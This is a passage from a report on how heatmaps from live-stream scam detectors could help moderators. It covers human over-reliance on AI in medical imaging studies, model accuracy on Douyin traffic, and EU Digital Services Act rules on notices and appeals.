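| Wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmap didn't help when the model was right, and accuracy fell slightly when the model was wrong. On X-rays with a real abnormality, the heatmap lowered accuracy significantly, from 65.9% to 57.6%. Showing the model's verdict then raised it to 72.4%. The model was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and many participants used their phones, so the results are weak evidence about good software in a hospital. They do suggest that people can find a heatmap hard to use if they don't know which verdict it supports.

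False alarms are the more important mistakes for a moderator. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without software that marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the software marked a harmless spot, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 such readings, but the effect on the inexperienced readers is too large to dismiss.

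A heatmap could in theory reduce over-reliance on a model by showing that it had a bad reason for its verdict. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with deliberately biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% when an ordinary model came with image-based explanations. With the biased models, accuracy fell substantially, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations did not prevent this, even though they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A faithful heatmap therefore protects reviewers only if they recognise that the highlighted evidence is irrelevant and change their decision.

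For the pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. In this study too, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with additional numbers reduced over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions.

### Does the heatmap add anything to the verdict?

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 22 that measured whether clinicians found explanations useful for their work, 20 reported a positive result. Only six tested directly whether explanations made decisions safer when the model was wrong. Two of these found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies as having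 a low risk of bias.

In one of those eight, Jin and colleagues measured the effect of the heatmap separately from that of the model's verdict. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 scans and were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with the model's verdict and 88.5% with both the verdict and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong. In another of the eight, by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. When Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians heatmaps of chest X-rays during normal work, the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

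The main positive result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with an AI's verdict either alone or with an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the results for diseased and healthy images, was 79.1% with the verdict alone and 83.8% with explanations. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased images, so the whole gain came from healthy images, where the share wrongly judged to be diseased must have fallen from about 32% to 23%. In a queue with 140 normal cases for each real one, that would mean about 13 fewer false accusations per real case, with no more missed cases.

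Doctors can also reject a model's correct verdict because the heatmap looks wrong. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant tumour that the model identified correctly. Seven of eight readers thought the model relied on the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of a benign lump. The researchers chose this case as an example of failure, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

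Some heatmaps look wrong because they mark the edge of the evidence. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, the model mostly highlighted the border between a tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists examined the tumour itself. The heatmap alone did not improve their accuracy, but a heatmap with a figure for the model's certainty raised it by 2.8%. Moderators might also struggle with a live-room heatmap that marked only the start and end of a sales pitch.

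### Remedies for over-reliance and what they cost

Asking reviewers to judge first lets them form their own opinion before they see the model's advice. Participants in the X-ray study by Rainey and colleagues judged first, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. The effect was much larger in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but the two studies used different tasks, models and ways of measuring it. Nobody in the X-ray study saw the advice first, so the study can't show how much judging first helped.

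German breast screening uses a version of this remedy in routine work. If a radiologist judges an examination normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, a "safety net" prompts the radiologist to look again. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net cases, 30 seconds for examinations the software left unclassified and 16 seconds for those it labelled normal. The extra minute adds little to total reading time because such disagreements are rare.

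A programme can also treat the model as an independent reader and call in another person when it disagrees with the first one. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* found that this took substantially less human work than two human readings of each photograph of the retina, with comparable accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* puts the time at 25 seconds for a single reading of a mammogram and 132 seconds for settling a disagreement. If d is the share of cases with a disagreement, the average time per case is

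25 + 132d seconds.

With disagreements in 10% of cases, this is 38 seconds. In a moderation queue it would be about 156 seconds, because the model has flagged every room and a moderator who decides correctly will disagree with it in 140 of 141 cases. The platform would have to reserve the second look for rooms with especially high scores, or it would spend most of its time on false alarms the moderator had already recognised.

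The two positive safety results in the review by Ud Din and colleagues come from experiments led by Cabitza that changed what doctors saw. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of highlights, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten readers saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved both their accuracy and their judgement of when to trust the model. These experiments are small. Comparing several cases or arguments must also take longer than glancing at a highlight, but the review gives no figures for the extra time.

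Both ideas would suit live rooms. CS-VAR already finds similar patches from other rooms during training, and a platform could show these matches to moderators. The platform would have to add patches from normal rooms to the collection, or every comparison would make the room look worse. CAR-MIL's two maps could supply evidence for and against a violation.

Training reviewers to be critical may not be enough. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, neither a tutorial that encouraged reflection nor explanations significantly changed how radiologists assessed lung nodules. People also may not read longer explanations. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. They were not professionals, but a moderator with a long queue has even more reason to hurry.

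### What carries over to live rooms

Moderators see the alarm before the heatmap, so the most relevant experiments are those that added a heatmap or an explanation to a verdict or score, as the ones with neurosurgeons, lung X-rays and fraud analysts did. The benefit in these experiments ranged from none to moderate. The aneurysm experiment compared reading marked scans with reading scans unaided, so some of the harm may have come from the alarm itself, which moderators will see with or without a heatmap.

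Experience protected readers against false marks in the aneurysm experiment, but only partly against wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. Moderators can gain similar experience with familiar kinds of fraud. Aneurysms look much the same from year to year, but scammers invent new stories, and experience will help less with those. Scams may also be harder to recognise than stolen cards because the victims pay willingly. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes that analysts stop 85% of flagged payments from hijacked accounts but only 55% of those in which someone has talked the victim into paying. It also assumes a median review time of six minutes, for which the researchers found no public source.

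The error rates in these experiments are very different from those in moderation. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust with ten correct suggestions. If only one room in a moderator's queue of 141 is risky, there is a 93% chance that the first ten alarms will all be false. This moderator is unlikely to trust the model blindly. The greater danger may be that the moderator learns to dismiss alarms and overlooks the real one. Experiments with mostly correct advice can't measure that risk.

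Fraud analysts and radiologists also examine less material per case than moderators do, so their results may understate how much time a heatmap could save in a live room. The medical results are less encouraging for detecting coordination. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, marked regions helped radiologists check single lesions but did not show how the model had combined them into a cancer stage. A moderator could similarly see that a pitch and several testimonials were marked, but not how the model had combined them into a risk score.

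Retailers eventually learn about many of their mistakes, because the owner of a stolen card usually disputes the charge. When a platform lets a job scam continue, it finds out only if a victim connects the loss with the room and reports it. If a moderator stops the stream in time, the theft may never happen, and nobody can check whether it would have.

Over-reliance is hard to measure without a known correct answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found over-reliance in 15.6% of readings when the images' original labels were treated as correct. Leaving out ambiguous images reduced the figure to 11.4%, and using an independent radiologist's labels for the remaining images reduced it to 7.8%. A platform that judged its moderators against earlier moderators' verdicts could likewise mistake a disagreement about the rules for over-reliance. It might also miss errors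 that both groups made because they trusted the same model.

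## What platforms report and what an enforcement decision must show

ByteDance, the company behind Douyin, has tested AC-MIL and CS-VAR on production traffic. The published results measure how well the models separate risky rooms from normal ones. Neither paper reports what moderators decided, how long they took or how many sanctions the platform later reversed, so the results don't show whether a heatmap helps moderators.

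### Accuracy on past rooms

Both models did better than every earlier method in the comparisons Qiao and colleagues report in *Live or Lie* and *Deja Vu in Plots*. The last two columns of the table show the share of normal rooms each model flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the risky ones.

| Model | PR-AUC, May data | PR-AUC, June data | Normal rooms flagged, May | Normal rooms flagged, June |
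|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer over all actions | 0.719 | 0.680 | 15.8% | 15.7% |
| Additive pooling | 0.720 | 0.684 | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Conjunctive pooling (MILLET) | 0.724 | 0.694 | 14.2% | 15.0% |
| Attention pooling | 0.725 | 0.695 | 14.4% | 14.8% |
| Best earlier method on each measure | 0.735 | 0.703 | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| AC-MIL | 0.768 | 0.731 | 12.6% | 13.5% |
| CS-VAR | 0.772 | 0.732 | 11.9% | 13.4% |

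AC-MIL's PR-AUC is about 4% higher than the best earlier method's on each dataset, but AC-MIL reduces false alarms by a smaller percentage. On the roughly 10,000 normal rooms in the June test, it would raise about 1,340 false alarms, compared with about 1,360 for the best earlier method.

The CS-VAR paper doesn't include AC-MIL in its comparison, but the two papers use the same test rooms. CS-VAR is ahead by 0.005 on the May data and by 0.001 on the June data. These differences are too small to decide which of the two heatmaps moderators should see.

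Among the simpler models, conjunctive pooling did almost exactly as well as attention pooling on Douyin's rooms, and additive pooling did slightly worse. Conjunctive and additive pooling both provide signed scores, so producing these scores seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, although nobody has tested a version of AC-MIL that does so.

### Tests on production traffic

The production tests compare the new models with two already in use. One is an XGBoost model, a large collection of decision trees that makes a preliminary judgement from the streamer's history and statistics about the room. The other is a Transformer that processes all the room's actions as a single sequence. The table's third row comes from *Outsmarting the Chameleon* by Qiao and colleagues, which presents LPCD, the add-on module that splits a room's vector into intent and packaging.

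| Test days | New model | PR-AUC: new / Transformer / XGBoost | Normal rooms flagged at 90% recall: new / Transformer / XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 July 2025 | AC-MIL | 0.74 / 0.64 / 0.45 | 16.6% / 19.1% / 55.1% |
| 18–19 December 2025 | CS-VAR | 0.66 / 0.61 / 0.45 | 19.1% / 21.7% / 44.8% |
| 18–19 January 2026 | LPCD | 0.66 / 0.59 / 0.42 | 16.3% / 22.9% / 57.8% |

The Transformer is the fairer comparison, because the XGBoost model only makes a preliminary judgement. In July, AC-MIL flagged 13% fewer normal rooms than the Transformer at the same recall. If one room in a thousand is risky, moderators would open about 184 normal rooms for each risky one instead of 212. The risk score alone provides this reduction in work, even if moderators never look at a heatmap.

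The tests took place on different days, so we can't use them to rank the new models. They also used logs with ten normal rooms for every risky one. *Outsmarting the Chameleon* calls its test an A/B test, which normally means running two systems side by side on a platform and comparing what happens. But the paper reports only the models' accuracy, not outcomes such as complaints from victims.

The recall figures depend on which rooms the platform has labeled risky, and those labels depend on manual review. If moderators mostly reviewed rooms that the older models had flagged, the scams those models missed would be counted as normal rooms. When a new model caught one of these scams, it would be counted as a false alarm.

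It is also unclear how early the models can detect a scam, because the papers don't report accuracy after five or ten minutes. The offline tests use up to 30 minutes of activity per room, and viewers stay for about 30 minutes on average, according to *Live or Lie*. A model that needed the full half hour would often flag the room after the first victims had left to contact the scammers.

### Three scams and their bright patches

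The papers give examples of what a moderator would find in a bright patch of the heatmap. In the handicraft room, the planted comments included "Got it from your assistant!" and one in which a self-described stay-at-home mother said she had really made money from the work.

CS-VAR's example is a kitten adoption scam. The streamer offered kittens at a low price, urged viewers to join a fan group and told them to contact an assistant about particular breeds. One viewer expressed interest, then repeatedly sent small gifts, while another posted a testimonial about a successful adoption. The heatmap marks the patches containing these actions as risky.

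An honest animal rescuer could produce nearly the same log, with a fan group, an assistant who answers questions and a grateful adopter in the comments. A dishonest one would differ in what happens after viewers contact the assistant, or in whether the same testimonial has appeared in other rooms. The bright patches on the heatmap give a moderator good reason to check these things, but they don't show whether the rescuer is honest.

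The covert gambling room is the hardest of the three. The streamer switched rapidly between live football scores without commentary, said the odds were changing fast and pointed at parts of the screen. Viewers then asked "Where to bet?" and "Which platform are you using?", and one shared the room with a specific bet. Several accounts replied with directions like "Check the top-left corner" and "Look at the host's profile".

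Qiao and colleagues infer from the speed and consistency of these replies that the accounts were planted. Most of the other suspicious participants were probably real users, so a bright patch on the heatmap could belong to a victim. Viewers' questions about where to bet are good evidence that someone is promoting gambling, not that the viewers did anything wrong.

### From a bright patch to a sanction

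If a moderator opens the gambling room because of its high risk score, the local scores can suggest where to start reading, which may save most of the 23 minutes needed to read the whole log. The moderator still has to read the comments around "Check the top-left corner" to find the question it answers. The moderator also needs the recording of the stream to see what was in that corner at that moment, because the log contains only occasional samples of on-screen text.

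The moderator then has to identify the rule the room broke. Neither published heatmap helps with this, because each gives a patch a single number for all kinds of violation. During CS-VAR's training, the language model assigns each room a category (fraud, gambling, sexual content or normal), but the small model that runs in production isn't trained to predict it. A model with a separate output for each category could at least suggest a section of the rules. The moderator would still have to explain, for example, why a stream counts as promoting gambling when the streamer never mentioned it.

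Choosing whom to sanction requires more evidence than stopping the stream does. If ten viewers have bright patches on the heatmap and three of them are accomplices, suspending all ten would punish seven potential victims. The moderator needs to know what role each account played. An account that asked where to bet was probably a target, while one that gave directions within seconds may have been an accomplice or a helpful viewer who had noticed the link.

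Activity in other rooms could help distinguish accomplices from helpful viewers. If the same account directed people to betting links in five unrelated rooms, it would probably not be a coincidence. CS-VAR's collection of past patches stores the session each patch came from, so a platform could use it to look for such repetition. The platform would have to add account identifiers if the collection doesn't already include them. Matching wording alone would not be enough, since honest viewers also use stock phrases.

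Stopping the stream is urgent because viewers may be about to lose money, but the platform can take longer to decide what to do about the accounts. *Deja Vu in Plots* (Qiao et al.) cites a news report that one platform sanctioned more than 50,000 streamers on its shopping streams between January and August 2025, or more than 200 a day. Reading one average room in full for each case would take about 80 hours a day, or the work of ten moderators.

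A large platform could easily afford to use the heatmap to sort through thousands of flagged rooms and have someone review the whole room before suspending an account. Mistakes in the heatmap would then cause fewer wrongful suspensions, but they could still lead moderators to dismiss real scams.

Whatever the moderator decides, the platform needs a record that another person can check. It should include the recording and comments from the relevant timeslots, the rule in question, the moderator's reasons, and the role of each sanctioned account. It should also include the risk score, the local scores and the model version, because a later version may score the same room differently. Without the underlying comments, nobody could tell from a saved heatmap whether the bright patches contained a violation.

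Platforms also have to keep the record long enough to answer complaints. China's 2016 provisions on live-streaming services required platforms to keep users' content and logs for 60 days. The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022, final text) gives users at least six months to complain about a decision. A platform that deleted its evidence after 60 days could not properly answer a complaint made in the fourth month.

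### What a notice has to contain

The Digital Services Act applies to services offered in the EU, so it covers TikTok there but not Douyin in China. Article 17 requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when a platform restricts a user's content, payments, access or account for breaking the law or the platform's terms. The platform must provide it by the date the restriction begins. The table lists the main items the statement must contain and what local scores can contribute to each.

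| Required information | What local scores can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The measure and, where relevant, its duration and territory | Nothing | The choice between stopping the stream and suspending accounts |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Times and accounts to check | The words, pictures and sequence of events that broke the rule |
| Any use of automated means | A record of how software flagged the room and ranked its parts | Whether a person confirmed the violation |
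| The law or contract term, with an explanation | A likely category, if the model has separate outputs | The exact term and why it applies |
| Ways to challenge the decision | Nothing | Instructions for complaints, dispute settlement and court action |

Article 17 requires the information to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", but it doesn't mention timestamps or clips. A platform that has used a heatmap to find the violation knows roughly when it happened, so it would be hard to argue that the platform couldn't reasonably include the time. Article 16, which covers users' reports of illegal content, is more explicit about location. It requires platforms to make it easy for users to state the content's "exact electronic location", such as a web address.

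In a complaint about Facebook's moderation decisions, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, argued that a statement of reasons must clearly identify the specific content. This is one party's interpretation, not a ruling, but it fits the statement's purpose, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as helping users to understand and potentially challenge decisions. A streamer can hardly challenge a decision if told only that something in a three-hour stream promoted gambling.

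A notice to a planted viewer is harder to write than one to the streamer. A comment such as "Look at the host's profile" breaks no rule on its face, so the notice has to describe the exchange that made it a violation. The score for that user and time slot might reflect the exchange, but "your comment received a score of 0.84" would not explain it.

Scammers may not be entitled to a statement. Article 17 exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", and the Act's introductory text mentions bots and fake accounts as typical ways of spreading it. The exception could cover a large network of planted accounts, but it less clearly covers a single room with three planted viewers. A platform that relied on it could also leave a wrongly suspended customer without an explanation.

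YouTube and Twitch have both moved towards showing users where a violation occurred. YouTube says it tells creators who receive a strike what content it removed, which policies the content violated, how the strike affects the channel and what they can do next. This list doesn't mention timestamps, but Tech Newsday's *YouTube To Test Time Stamps In Policy Violation Emails* (2021) describes an early test of them. Social Media Today later reported that selected creators were receiving timestamp alerts and could remove the relevant segment to keep the video online. YouTube also planned to show where each violation occurs, but this doesn't establish that every creator now gets that information.

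Streamers suspended by Twitch once had to guess what they had done. PC Gamer's *Twitch streamers will now get more insight into their suspensions* reported that Twitch had begun to include the name and date of the stream in its notices, but still didn't specify what in the content broke the rules. According to Gamble's *Twitch Updates Its Enforcement System to Include Expiration Periods for Violations*, Twitch has since announced that streamers will be able to view the chat message or part of the stream that triggered the action.

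A heatmap could help a platform choose such clips quickly. But in the gambling room, a single clip of the streamer pointing at the screen would look harmless, so the notice would need at least the streamer's hint, a viewer's question and the reply that led to the link, even if they came from different patches. A moderator should choose the excerpts, because the brightest patch may contain someone else's comment or evidence that the room was normal.

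### Appeals

An appeal should give the platform a chance to notice what the first moderator missed. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, users can complain electronically and free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". Appropriately qualified staff have to supervise the outcome, so the platform can't simply run the model again and reject the complaint because the score is still high. (Small platforms are generally exempt from the rules on complaints.)

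Timestamps can make appeals faster but also narrower. According to Search Engine Journal, YouTube's reviewers used the timestamp to check a restriction instead of watching the entire video, and creators could appeal each restriction only once. Checking only the timestamped part works well when the violation is a single scene. But in a live room, a streamer might have explained ten minutes later that the job training was free. An appeal reviewer who opened only the original bright patches would miss that explanation and repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

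The platform could let users point to other parts of the stream that support their case. It could also hide the heatmap from the second reviewer until they had decided. This would take more time, but only when someone appeals.

In an appeal, a local score can only help check whether a particular comment led the model to flag the room. If a streamer claims that a harmless comment caused the suspension, the platform can delete the comment, rerun the model and see whether it still flags the room. This test doesn't show whether anyone broke the rules, because a harmless comment can change the score a lot and a real violation may barely affect it. The result is useful for correcting the model but should not decide the appeal.

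Appeals need quick review because many sanctions are short. Twitch's suspensions range from 24 hours to 30 days, according to Net Influencer. A streamer with a one-day suspension may have served it before anyone reads the appeal. In the EU, users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, but that body normally has up to 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform. It would need a readable record even more, because its staff may know nothing about the model.

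Appeals could also supply some of the field evidence that the Douyin papers lack. Article 15 of the Act requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive, how long they take to decide them and how often they reverse a decision. Platforms must also report indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. A platform that gave heatmaps to a random half of its moderators could compare how often each group's decisions were reversed on appeal.

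Reversals would show only part of the effect. TikTok's figures for the last quarter of 2025 work out to nearly nine restored live sessions for every 100 suspended, but they don't show how many of the other 91 suspensions were also mistakes that nobody challenged. Reversals also don't count the scams that moderators let through. To estimate those, the platform would have to check a random sample of the rooms it had left running.

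Platforms' statements of reasons go automatically into a public database run by the European Commission, as *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) explains. Outside researchers can use it to study the reasons platforms give, but they would need the original streams to judge whether those reasons were right.

### When scammers change the script

A model's accuracy can fall within months as scammers change their methods. In *Outsmarting the Chameleon*, Qiao and colleagues took models trained on rooms from early June 2025 and tested them again in October. They also retrained AC-MIL on a week of October rooms to see how much fresh data would help.

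| Model and training data | Test days | PR-AUC | Normal rooms flagged at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-MIL, June | 16 June | 0.731 | 13.5% |
| AC-MIL, June | 16–17 October | 0.686 | 21.3% |
| AC-MIL, October | 16–17 October | 0.730 | 20.2% |
| LPCD with AC-MIL, June | 16–17 October | 0.729 | 17.3% |

The older AC-MIL flagged over 50% more normal rooms in October than in June. Qiao and colleagues attribute the model's decline to scammers repackaging old aims, such as presenting a job scam as a lottery. That probably explains part of it, but retraining restored nearly all of the lost PR-AUC while removing only about a seventh of the increase in false alarms. The October rooms may simply have been harder to classify. The scammers' scripts weren't the only change, since the October rooms also had more active viewers, 44 on average instead of 37.

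LPCD did about as well as the retrained model on PR-AUC and better on false alarms, without using any October labels. During training, it takes each risky room and replaces its packaging with the average packaging of normal rooms. If ℓ is the room's original logit and ℓ′ is the logit after the replacement, training adds a penalty in proportion to

(ℓ − ℓ′)².

If a model flagged a room mainly because of its lottery story, removing the story might lower the logit from 3 to 1, which gives a penalty of 4. A model that relied on the attempt to move viewers off the platform would get a smaller penalty. Training therefore favours evidence that remains when the story changes.

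The model has no labels for intent or packaging, so its intent and packaging parts may not match what people mean by those words. In one illustration, fake handicraft jobs and suspiciously cheap luxury goods form separate clusters by packaging but a single cluster by intent. Qiao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has found the shared aim of luring viewers off the platform. The same clusters could appear if the intent part only recorded that both kinds of room were risky, because training also pushes risky rooms away from normal ones in that part.

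LPCD has no heatmap, but a platform could make two by tracing the risk score back through the intent part and the packaging part separately. If the separation worked, the intent heatmap would be better evidence for a moderator, and the packaging heatmap would show which of the model's signals scammers could most easily evade.

LPCD's scores are harder to reproduce during an appeal, however, because they depend on recently processed rooms. The module multiplies each packaging number by

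typical size in normal training rooms / typical size in recent rooms.

If a number's average has doubled, LPCD halves the number, so the platform would have to save the recent averages with every decision.

CS-VAR's stored patterns can also go out of date. Its search returns the closest match from another room for every patch, and Qiao and colleagues mention no minimum similarity. A patch from a new kind of scam would still get a match, perhaps an irrelevant one. If moderators could see these matches, the platform should show how close each one is and leave out the poor ones.

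A new scam that the small model misses never enters the collection. Adding it by hand wouldn't help immediately, because the platform would still have to retrain the small model. Retraining AC-MIL took almost 22 hours, and the platform also has to wait for moderators to label enough new rooms.

The two published heatmaps are likely to fail in different ways when the script changes. AC-MIL's will still have bright patches, but they may be the wrong ones, while CS-VAR's could be dark throughout. If a room has a high risk score but a dark heatmap, the moderator should review more of the room's activity, because the score may reflect something that the patch scores don't cover.

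Scammers could also exploit the limit of 50 viewers per room by filling those places with accounts that send likes and posting the important testimonial from a quieter account. Moderators could then find the testimonial only in the full log.

Detailed notices would help scammers adapt, because they could use a timestamp to find which part of the script to rewrite. But honest streamers need the same detail to correct a mistake or contest a false accusation. A platform can limit the damage by showing users their own words and the rule they broke, while withholding the local scores and thresholds. Scammers would still learn something from every suspension, because they can open a new account, change one line and see whether the next stream is suspended too.
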